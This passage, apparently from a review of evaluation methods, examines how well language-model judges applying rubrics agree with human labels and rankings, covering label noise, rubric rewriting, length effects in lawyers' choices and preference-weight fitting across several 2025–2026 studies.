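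In ProfBench, the person who labeled a report had also written the criteria and knew what they meant. To check whether others understood the criteria the same way, Wang and colleagues had two more people with the same expertise relabel 1,127 items. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.912. If about half the items were met, that would be roughly 96% agreement. The best judge's macro F1 was much lower, at 0.792, so noise in the labels can explain only a little of the judge's disagreement with them.

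In other cases, noise in the human labels may explain more of the disagreement. Han and Kim point out that physicians' agreement on HealthBench is itself limited, so even an ideal judge could not score close to 1. In ResearchRubrics, "expert" means someone with a strong science or engineering background who is good at designing and evaluating tasks, not a specialist in the subject of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues report that the best human agreement was 12 to 17 percentage points higher than the judges'.

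The number of permitted answers also affects agreement, although less than it first appears. The judges in ResearchRubrics could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and their macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised it to between 0.72 and 0.76. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, but merging two answers removes every disagreement between them by definition and raises the score for guessing from about a third to about a half. To find out whether judges and people agree more on yes-or-no questions, researchers would have to ask both of them such questions.

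The wording of a criterion can strongly affect how well a model's verdicts agree with people's. Adding a few short examples to each ResearchRubrics criterion raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's two-level macro F1 by 0.012 to 0.028, depending on which system wrote the reports. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, the score fell by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. If so, and if people labeled only the original wording, as seems likely, the judge and the people were applying different criteria. Han and Kim also had a language model rewrite criteria but told it not to add requirements. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three of their datasets.

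They also found that their judges did worse with the published HealthBench grading instructions than with their own shorter format. Macro F1 was lower by 0.062 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.088), even though the published instructions require an explanation before the verdict. One of their preliminary checks shows how an explanation can fail to help. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Given an artificial response made up entirely of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that it failed the criterion, then returned "met". An agreement statistic counts this like any other error, although the judge read the response correctly and the error came from the criterion's confusing negative.

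People and model judges can also receive different instructions. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had 25 machine-learning experts assess research plans for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. The experts tended to mark an item as satisfied if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They accepted 73.8% of items for plans from the original model and 79.8% for plans from the trained one. The model graders had to mark an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, on matters such as detail, justification and cost. Goel and colleagues made this rule stricter because smaller models had been too lenient.

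A judge that follows the stricter rule will tend to have low sensitivity and high specificity against the experts' labels, like the judge in the invented table. Low agreement would then be weak evidence of whether it could have applied the experts' rule. Goel and colleagues report a kappa of 0.297 between the majority verdict of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and the experts' majority under the same guidelines. But they don't tie it to individual rubric items, so it doesn't belong with the four results above.

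A judge's errors can depend on which system wrote the response. In ProfBench, Wang and colleagues compared the share of criteria each judge marked as met with the share people marked as met, separately for reports by o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning was harsher than people on all three, by 8 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4.1 nano was 14.5 points harsher than people on o3 but only 0.7 points harsher on Grok 4. Using it to compare the two would put o3 almost 14 points too low relative to Grok 4.

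A judge can come close to the human rate and still be useless, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. One version of Qwen3-30B came within 1.3 points of the human rate for all three systems, yet its macro F1 was 0.415. That is worse than guessing, so something may have gone wrong with its output.

### Agreement among judges

Agreement among several judges does not measure their agreement with people, though researchers often treat it as a sign of quality. Five identical copies of the strict judge in the invented table would agree on all 1,000 items, but their kappa with people would still be 0.25, and their verdicts alone would not reveal the 420 items they all missed.

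Real data also show that a judge can agree with itself more than it agrees with humans. When Xie and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each of ten solutions, its verdicts agreed with one another at a rate of 0.983, compared with 0.893 for the human labels. The gap can be far larger. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 responses three times each for overall quality on a scale of 0 to 100. They gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of responses, but their average scores correlated with those of nine human annotators at only 0.275 and 0.340. These are weak judges giving overall scores, so the results are only weak evidence about criterion verdicts from current models.

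For more than two judges, a common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed among the judges' scores for the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among items. Both are computed from the judges' scores alone, without human labels. On a scale with several levels, a difference of three levels counts for more than a difference of one. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

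### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

Disagreement among judges could still be useful if it reveals which parts of a rubric are unclear. Han and Kim tested whether researchers can find and repair those parts using judges alone, and whether the repairs bring the judges closer to people. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, splits the rubric for each quality, such as the coherence of a summary, into short clauses. For HealthBench, the 34 official criteria serve as the clauses.
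2. Five judges assess a development sample, a fifth of the data. They mark each clause as passed, failed or not applicable and give brief reasons.
3. For each clause, the researchers compute how often the ten possible pairs of judges gave different answers. They select the most contested clauses, up to five for each quality and never more than half.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after seeing the items that divided the judges and the reasons they gave. Where possible, it adds examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

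A further stage was supposed to hand some clauses over to simple programs, but the editor found none of the 75 clauses suitable.

Almost any edit that adds examples or context might make judges agree more. Han and Kim therefore built a control version of each rubric. The same editor rewrote the same number of clauses under the same rules, but these were drawn at random from the clauses not selected for repair. If the repaired version does better than the control, the choice of clauses probably matters. The two versions were closely but not perfectly matched, since 16 of the 23 control clauses received examples, compared with 12 of the 23 contested clauses.

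The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored three datasets:

- SummEval, 400 news summaries. Three experts had rated each on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, from 1 to 5.
- HealthBench, 1,000 items with physicians' yes-or-no labels.
- USR Topical-Chat, 360 chatbot replies. Three annotators had rated each on six qualities.

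Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation in their own version-controlled protocol, though not in an outside registry. They would count an increase in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The table gives the nine main comparisons, with intervals in brackets.

| Data | Alpha among judges, repaired minus original | Alpha among judges, repaired minus control | Agreement with people, repaired minus original |
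|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021), Kendall's τ |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003), macro F1 |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023), Spearman's ρ |

On SummEval, the repairs raised agreement among the judges from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting random clauses produced almost none of this gain. However, the judges' average scores did not move detectably closer to the experts'.

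The editor is one of the three Claude judges, so the new wording may simply have suited Claude models. There is some reason to doubt this, because average agreement on SummEval (a weighted kappa) rose more among the three small judges from different companies (from 0.578 to 0.654) than among the three Claude judges (from 0.707 to 0.757). The comparison is rough because Haiku is in both groups.

Kendall's τ measures agreement with the experts as the share of pairs of summaries that the judges and the experts put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the original value of 0.501 means they ordered about 75% of pairs the same way. The interval for the change, −0.037 to 0.021, runs from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about one. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a small improvement or deterioration is quite possible. Han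 and Kim ran no equivalence test, which would have checked whether the change was small enough to ignore, and they warn against reading their result as evidence of no change.

The comparison with the original rubric also mixes two changes, the list format and the rewriting. Presenting the rubric as a list of clauses, before any were rewritten, lowered τ from 0.501 to 0.480, although the interval for that drop includes zero. Rewriting the contested clauses brought τ to 0.494, so it may have recovered part of a loss caused by the list format. Rewriting random clauses as a control did at least as well, with a τ of 0.516.

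Comparing the repaired version directly with the control avoids the effect of the list format. The repaired version agreed less with people on all three datasets, by 0.022 on SummEval (interval −0.043 to 0.000), 0.007 on HealthBench (−0.027 to 0.013) and 0.012 on USR (−0.025 to 0.001). All three intervals include zero, and the control's extra examples may have helped it. The results at most suggest that the repaired version agrees less with people, and they do not support the idea that increasing agreement among judges increases their agreement with people.

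On HealthBench and USR, the repairs' effects on agreement among judges did not meet the standard set in advance. Agreement among judges rose by 0.027 on USR, which was below the threshold and not significant after correction for nine tests (p = 0.070). Agreement with physicians on HealthBench fell by 0.023, which was also not significant after correction (p = 0.155), though the uncorrected interval excludes zero.

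The HealthBench result is also a weak test of the procedure, because only five of the 34 criteria were rewritten, and these covered 15% of the items. If the repairs had helped those items as much as they helped SummEval, overall alpha would have changed by roughly 0.01, too little for the study to detect reliably. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities, which left less to repair.

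Han and Kim offer a plausible reason why consensus on SummEval rose without a matching gain in agreement with experts. Disagreement among judges shows that a clause is ambiguous, but not which meaning the annotators intended. The editor picks one meaning, and all the judges follow it. If that meaning is wrong, judges that were sometimes right before will now all be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean, but they did not test this approach.

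## What human rankings measure

Someone who ranks four responses to a prompt answers one question, which is how good each response is overall compared with the others. Their answer depends on how they read each response, how much they care about each quality, and habits such as a liking for long or neatly formatted text. A simplified way to write this for person r is

U_r(p, x) = g_r(h_1, …, h_K) + b_r(p, x) + e

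Here h_1 to h_K are the labels that r would give the response on K criteria, and g_r is how r combines them. b_r is the effect of everything the criteria leave out, and e is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. The ranking records only the order of U_r across the responses.

A ranking discards most of the information that labels would contain. Judging four responses on six yes-or-no criteria gives 24 labels, with about 16.8 million possible combinations, but four responses can be ranked in only 24 ways. A ranking also only compares the responses with each other. If none of the four states the main risk, one of them still comes first, whereas a person labeling that criterion would answer "no" four times.

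Human rankings depend on whether people rate responses or choose between them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate responses from 1 to 7 and separately choose between pairs of them. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the choice differed from the order the ratings implied. This figure includes cases where the ratings were tied but the choice was not, and the choices themselves were noisy. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

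### What averaging removes

Combining several people's rankings loses more information. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose a blunt response over a tactful one. All 100 may lean slightly towards bluntness, each choosing it 60% of the time. Or 60 may always want bluntness and 40 may always want tact. Or 20 may want bluntness while the other 80 have no opinion and pick at random. The logistic model of pairs fits the same difference in S, about 0.4, in all three cases, even though only the second has two groups who want different things.

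In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research to distinguish people who answer without having an opinion, people who construct a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, people who understand the question differently, and people with a genuine preference. They argue that researchers should find out which of these cases they are dealing with before aggregating responses. Asking the same question again can reveal that someone has no opinion, but not that they understand the question differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both answer consistently.

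Ghafouri and colleagues analysed existing human ratings of harm, a contested matter, and found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts. But they accept that a choice between two concrete responses often rests on a stable preference, particularly when one is clearly better.

### Lawyers' choices and lawyers' rubric scores

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of rankings with rubrics. It uses 30 tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or analysing a court order, from a collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Some criteria award points for content, structure or style, and others deduct points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

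The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses at three levels of quality. Its instructions set the same level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") for six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. It wrote 50 versions of each task's response at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

The 51 practicing lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one response from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better response in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so no lawyer used both on the same task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

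| Lawyers' results | Choices between pairs | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the response from the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per assessment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The difference was 0.758 in rank correlation (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021) and 0.127 in win rate (0.067 to 0.186). The win rate is the share of pairs in which the lawyer chose the response from the higher level or gave it the higher score. Tied scores count as half.

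The first row looks much stronger than the second because it pools the lawyers' answers before comparing them with the intended order. The lawyers made about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 people independently pick the higher level 66.9% of the time, their majority will pick it about 93% of the time. The pooled choices put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order. The correlation of 0.908 therefore describes the lawyers' pooled judgment rather than that of a single lawyer, whose choice matched the intended order about two times in three.

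The lawyers also agreed with one another less than the first row suggests. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task favored the same level 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if each had independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time. These choices therefore show no sign of a shared view about particular tasks beyond a general preference for the higher level, although differences between versions of the responses could be hiding one.

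Pooling did not do the same for the rubrics. It removes random error, but it can't help if the expected score hardly differs between levels. In about three quarters of single-criterion comparisons, responses from two different levels received the same points. When the points differed, the higher level received more points somewhat more often than the lower one. For instance, "excellent" responses received more points than "good" ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%.

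A tie isn't necessarily a mistake. All three responses may meet the criterion, in which case it can't help rank them. Yang and colleagues also checked whether the criteria addressed the wrong things. Of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, 67 related to one of the six dimensions, mostly completeness. The rubrics therefore overlapped with what the researchers had varied, but may have included few criteria about nuance or judgment.

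### The intended order as a standard

Yang and colleagues constructed the quality levels to avoid a circular test. Choices between pairs would win by definition if lawyers' preferences defined quality, and rubric scores would win by definition if the rubric defined it. But the constructed order is based on the quality level the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to produce, and a response it was told to make "excellent" is not necessarily better legal work.

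Some evidence suggests that the levels differ in quality. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of producing differences and found this one realistic. GPT-5.4 ranked "excellent" above "good" in 69 of 100 pairs and "good" above "intermediate" in 67 of 100. The researchers avoided a starker contrast because it might have made the comparisons trivial.

The results by experience give a reason for doubt. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice chose the higher level 74.3% of the time, but those with 20 years or more chose it only 55.7% of the time. The senior lawyers may have been less careful, or they may not value what the model produced when told to be excellent. There were only seven of them, so the difference could also be due to chance.

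The intended order also almost matched an order by length. The response from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the human comparisons, and "excellent" responses were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones. A program that always chose the longer response would have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did.

### Reversing the lengths

To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each "excellent" response and had the model rewrite the lower-level response paired with it to reverse the difference in word count. For example, if the "excellent" response had 1,500 words and the other had 1,000, the rewritten one would have about 2,000.

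The lawyers originally chose the "excellent" response in 70.3% of these pairs. After the reversal they chose it in 43.7%, a drop of 26.7 percentage points (95% interval 11.3 to 41.1). They tended to choose the longer response both times.

The researchers divide the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

This assumes that being longer helps the "excellent" response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changes nothing else that affects the choice. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length is associated with about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is imprecise. The interval for the remaining share is 5.8% to 56.5%, which puts the share associated with length between about 44% and 94%.

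The assumption could fail in either direction. A model asked for twice as many words may add useful analysis, so that L includes some real quality. It may also pad the text, in which case the lawyers would have liked length even more if the added words had been good. Yang and colleagues don't call the 66% a bias, because careful legal work often takes more words to cover exceptions. One result suggests that the lawyers weren't simply rewarding length. In the original comparisons, they chose the higher level 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% of the time when it was largest.

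*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people evaluated a language model's answers most accurately when the answers were of medium length. Preferring the longest response could therefore mean choosing one in which errors are harder for a reader to spot.

### What criterion scores leave unexplained

Even when the same person scores the criteria and gives the overall judgment, the scores don't fully determine the judgment. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied this in 75,859 peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave it an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Some reviewers may have used language models, but the criterion scores and the overall rating came from the same review, so a separate judge misreading a criterion can't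 explain why the scores don't fully determine the rating.

Kitch and Shah estimated how reviewers as a group turn criterion scores into an overall rating, assuming little more than that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the rating. The median review's overall rating was still about 0.8 points from the one its criterion scores implied, and 1% of reviews were more than 3 points away. Part of this gap is rounding, because a reviewer whose scores implied a 5 had to give a 4 or a 6. In a simplified model that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, replacing each rating with the implied one changed about 16% of decisions.

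One more point on a criterion raised the reviewers' overall rating by about 0.4 when the other scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. Better presentation, for example, raised the rating more when the paper was already strong, so the ratings were not a weighted sum of the criterion scores either.

Hotel reviews on Tripadvisor show a similar limit. For 332,349 reviews from 2019, Kitch and Shah predicted each guest's overall rating from six criterion scores, including cleanliness, service and location. Their flexible method had a mean squared error of 0.217 on held-out reviews, or a typical error of a little under half a star. They estimate that 0.204 of that would remain under any rule that never lowers the overall rating when a criterion score improves. They conclude that a large amount of the variability in overall scores can't be explained by the criterion scores.

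These figures measure the size of errors, not the percentage of an overall judgment that lies outside the criteria. They may also understate the gap because of the halo effect. The unexplained part can include qualities missing from the form, differences in what people care about, and inconsistency. Kitch and Shah suggest using the written comments to explain more of it.

### Expectations about the model

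An overall judgment can also reflect what the person expected beforehand. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, July 2026), 162 people in the United States each used one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks. Before starting, each person saw a page that described their model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one from the same family.

People who thought they had a stronger model began with a better opinion of it. The difference shrank with use but did not disappear. The quality of what people produced depended on the model they actually used, not on how it was described to them. Changes in their opinion had no detectable relation to that quality (standardized coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two measures of opinion). These changes were much more closely related to whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and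 to how much their confidence in doing the tasks had grown (0.47 and 0.36).

The lack of an observed link with quality is weaker evidence against a relationship than it looks, because noisy quality scores can hide a real one. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30. The raters' scores correlated with one another at about the same level.

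Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the preference data behind public leaderboards, but they measured people's opinions of a model after using it, not their rankings of responses. A person ranking four unlabeled responses has no description of the model to react to, unless they recognize its style. Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's identity, which is easy in a ranking study, or measuring expectations alongside the ratings.

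### Tacit quality or unwanted features

When a human ranking disagrees with a good rubric, people may be recognizing qualities that nobody managed to write down. Yang and colleagues mention persuasive force and strategic judgment, which an experienced lawyer may notice in a brief without being able to list the signs in advance. The remainder Q gives this some support, since its interval of 0.7 to 13.2 points excludes zero, so something besides length probably favored the "excellent" responses. But the lawyers may have been reacting to stylistic traces of the instruction. Comparing two texts may also be easier than scoring one, which would give choices an advantage over scores even if the rubric covered every relevant quality.

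The other interpretation is that rankings reward things the criteria were written to exclude. The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blinded choices by more than 736 clinicians between responses from 13 language models. The clinicians also rated the responses from −2 to +2 on criteria including accuracy and harmlessness. Surface features alone predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness together.

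That result needs careful interpretation because the "surface" group included the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as well as length. A complete answer can be safer, so preferring it isn't superficial. Elhassan and colleagues also report that the preferred response was no safer than the other in a substantial fraction of choices, but that fraction includes ties in safety, where a clinician has to choose on some other ground. The data more strongly support treating preference and safety as separate measures than concluding that clinicians prefer style to safety.

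Using a rubric doesn't automatically prevent an answer's length from affecting its score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) used language models to assess answers to medical questions. On one set of questions, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher and score 0.59 more on the rubric. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion, so some of the higher score may be deserved.

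It also has more chances to go wrong. When GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics, the average points awarded rose from 9.4 for "intermediate" responses to 10.3 for "excellent" ones, but the deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, more than cancelling the gain. If those deductions were correct, the rubric helped identify faults that a quick comparison might miss. The lawyers' rubric scores don't show the same pattern, since removing their deductions made little difference to the order.

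Yang and colleagues tested one set of rubrics, on American commercial law, against an order they had constructed themselves. Other rubrics might do better, and they do not conclude that rubrics are useless. A rubric also lets people inspect each criterion and see why one response scored higher than another, which a choice between two responses does not. For example, someone checking whether a memo contains an invented case needs the label on that criterion, whatever the memo's rank.

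### What a mismatch can mean

In the invented study of advice about a deposit, the rubric score put response A ahead of response B, but person 3 preferred B. The judge had found that A names a concrete next step, while B explains technical terms and says when to get expert help. Several explanations fit:

- The judge was wrong about a criterion. Person 3 might say that A's next step is too vague to count as concrete.
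- Person 3 agrees with every verdict but cares more about explained terms than the fitted weights imply, or doesn't combine qualities by adding them up.
- B has a merit that no criterion covers, such as noticing that the renter is being rushed.
- B is longer or better formatted, and the researchers meant to ignore that.
- Person 3 has no real preference between the two and might choose A tomorrow.

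The first explanation is a problem with how a criterion is measured, and the third is a gap in the rubric. If the fourth is right, the rubric may be working as intended and the ranking is the wrong standard for it. The ranking alone isn't enough to distinguish the explanations. Person 3's own labels on the two responses would help test the first, and asking for the ranking again would help test the last.

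## What predicting held-out rankings can show

A single disagreement between a score and a ranking has too many possible causes to be informative. Researchers usually rely instead on pair accuracy over hundreds of prompts. The strength of this evidence depends on what they held out and what they compared the score with.

### Where the formula comes from

The logistic model of pairs follows from a simple account of how people choose between two responses, x and x′, to the same prompt. Suppose a person's opinion of x at the moment of choosing is S(x) + e, where S(x) is the rubric score and e is a random term for everything the score misses. The person chooses x when S(x) + e is larger than S(x′) + e′, or equivalently when

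e′ − e < S(x) − S(x′)

If e′ − e follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, this happens with probability σ(S(x) − S(x′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Since the score is a weighted sum of verdicts,

P(a person prefers x to x′) = σ(w · (m(x) − m(x′)))

Here m(x) is the list of the judge's verdicts on x, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the two responses differ only on a criterion with weight 0.7, the odds are about 2 to 1 that the person prefers the response the judge marked 1 on that criterion.

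The size of the weights depends on how noisy the choices are. If people chose more carelessly, all the weights would shrink towards zero even if their priorities stayed the same. Ratios between weights are therefore easier to compare across studies than the weights themselves.

The fitted weights are those that make the observed preferences most probable. If large weights aren't penalized, then across all the training pairs in which only one response received a 1 on "states the main risk", the model predicts that people choose that response exactly as often as they did. This holds whether or not the 1s are correct.

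### Earlier versions of the method

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) applied this formula to response length and to GPT-3.5's ratings of responses on 13 other features, such as factuality and readability. They fitted the weights to people's choices and compared this method with the conventional one of fine-tuning a language model to output a single preference score.

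In one test, Go and colleagues trained two copies of each kind of model on separate sets of 10,000 choices. They used the first copy to select the best of many responses and checked whether the second copy also scored it highly. The two copies' scores stayed much closer together for the feature-based model, which Go and colleagues attribute to that model having only 14 coefficients to fit.

In another test, each model selected the best of 16 responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant. Claude 2 preferred the response selected by the version using GPT-3.5 to a random one from the same 16 in 81.0% of comparisons, compared with 58.8% for the conventional model's selection. This result shows agreement between language models, since no people took part in the comparison.

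*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) works in the other direction and derives the criteria from the preferences. A language model receives pairs of responses with the preferred one marked and proposes principles that could explain each choice. The procedure merges similar principles and keeps those that help a model reproduce the choices. A judge then uses the remaining principles to choose between responses in new pairs. The principles have no fitted weights, so the judge has to balance them itself.

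Findeis and colleagues tested the lists on 65 unseen pairs from AlpacaEval, labeled by the majority choice of four human annotators. The judges, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, matched these labels about as well with the principles as without them, which is unsurprising if they had already learned in training what people generally prefer. When the researchers reversed all the labels, GPT-4o's agreement with them rose from 27% without principles to 66% with them. The principles therefore carried information, even though they made little difference on the original labels.

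*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to find the features. According to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), the method converts each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other for each pair of responses. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to express each difference with a few features from a small set. A language model then describes each feature, and a further test checks the description on new pairs.

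Wedgwood and colleagues applied the method to the choices that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash made on 27,734 pairs. Of 32 features, 18 received a description that passed the test. These features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Methods that learned their features from the judges' choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but most of their features had no description that passed, and no method had more than six that did.

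### Fitting new weights to fixed comparisons

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 28 September 2026), a much larger study, examines whether judges disagree because they detect different qualities in a response or because they give weight to different ones. It covers 50,013 response pairs from 17 public sources, 21 judges and 87 attributes, including clarity, empathy and factual accuracy. For each pair and attribute, the judge picks the response that has more of the attribute. It does this once with the responses in each order, and the answer counts only if it is the same both times. These comparisons took 182.7 million calls to the judges.

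These comparisons replace m(x) − m(x′) in the formula with +1, −1 or 0. Like rankings, they are only relative.

Judges that chose different responses overall still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, which Cao and colleagues call hidden consensus. This figure excludes two small judges with a strong position bias and counts only comparisons on which both judges gave a stable answer, about 22% of the possible ones. Requiring stable answers raised agreement on attributes much more than on overall choices. On the same pairs, average agreement on attributes was 90.7% with this requirement and 76.5% without it, while average agreement on overall choices was 77.1% with it and 76.7% without it. Agreement was also lower on some of the most important attributes. Across all 21 judges, those that chose different responses agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

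Cao and colleagues then fitted weights to each judge's own overall choices. Refitting on different halves of the data gave similar weights for each judge (reliability 0.911 to 0.986), but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.609. Judges seem to have different and fairly stable priorities, at least when those priorities are described as a weighted sum.

The main experiment kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to 75% of the labels in each source. The rest, 11,765 pairs in total, were held out. Agreement with the held-out labels rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.48% to 71.97%.

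| Sources | Judge's own choice | Reweighted comparisons | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 66.5% | 72.0% | 5.5 |
| All except RM-Bench | 66.6% | 70.6% | 4.0 |
| Nine with human labels | 62.3% | 67.0% | 4.7 |
| RM-Bench alone | 65.1% | 94.4% | 29.4 |

These are averages over the 21 judges, with each source counting equally. Only nine of the 17 sources record people's choices. Two have labels from AI systems and six from benchmarks, where the better response may be the one with the correct answer.

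High accuracy on RM-Bench can mislead. In the pairs that Cao and colleagues took from it, the correct response is plain and the wrong one is more elaborately formatted and usually longer. The longer response is correct in only 3.8% of these pairs, so a rule that always chose the shorter response would be right on about 96%, more than the reweighted judges' average.

The gain also reflects more than a change of weights, because the two columns come from different procedures. In the first, the judge chooses a response once, seeing the responses in only one order, and an unreadable answer counts as an error. The second combines up to 87 comparisons that the judge made in both orders, and always produces a choice. For instance, Qwen3.5-4B agreed with people on 33.7% of summaries before reweighting, well below chance, and 61.1% afterwards. Some of that improvement may come from repairing bad output.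 A cleaner test would compare two weighted sums of the same comparisons, one with the judge's old weights and one with the new.

Fitting weights needs few labels. With 256 labels per source, it beat fine-tuning for all four judges Cao and colleagues tested. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four, perhaps because it can learn priorities that change from prompt to prompt.

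### When accuracy rises and the weights move away

Cao and colleagues also tried giving the judge a rubric. For each judge and source, they wrote the six attributes with the largest fitted weights as criteria and asked the judge to choose a response with these in mind. They then estimated the judge's new weights from its choices and compared them with the weights fitted to the labels. They measured similarity as a cosine, scaled so that 100 means the two sets of weights are proportional.

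| Judge | Accuracy without rubric | Accuracy with rubric | Weight similarity without rubric | Weight similarity with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 60.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 51.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.9 | 71.9 |

On Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric raised accuracy by 3 points while the judge's estimated weights moved away from those that best fit the labels. Better prediction therefore doesn't require the weights to move closer to that target. However, this result comes from one judge, and weighted sums of the original comparisons predicted its choices less well with the rubric (74.2%) than without it (77.1%). The rubric may have changed how the judge assessed the attributes, and the estimated weights can't show such a change.

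### What the human study compared

*JudgeProfile* includes a small study in which seven people assessed 23 response pairs. They agreed with one another on 92.3% of the attribute comparisons and 62.1% of the overall choices. These figures measure agreement among people, so they do not show that people's attribute judgements match the models'.

In an appendix comparison, the majority of people and the majority of models gave the same answer on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, and the people were tied on the other. Their overall majorities matched on only 13 of the 22 pairs where the people had a majority.

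This evidence about the attributes is encouraging but narrow. Cao and colleagues picked the pairs to make the differences easy to inspect and asked people about only two or three attributes per pair. A majority of 21 judges can also be right when an individual judge is wrong. The questions were about which response had more of an attribute, so the answers can't show whether judges and people would agree that a response meets a criterion.

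### What a good result supports

If a score does well on held-out rankings, researchers can say that it predicts these people's choices on similar prompts and responses. This is useful for tasks such as selecting among new responses of the same kind. But the result applies to the score as a whole, and researchers need other evidence to interpret the individual weights and criterion names.

The restriction to similar prompts and responses matters in practice. Wedgwood and colleagues found that people and language models agreed on about 70% of general conversations, but GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on about 30% of questions about academia and law. Choosing at random would have given 50%. In Cao and colleagues' data, choosing the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels from one source, Nectar, and 27% from another, PPE Best-of-K. Weights fitted to Nectar would therefore predict the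 PPE Best-of-K labels badly.

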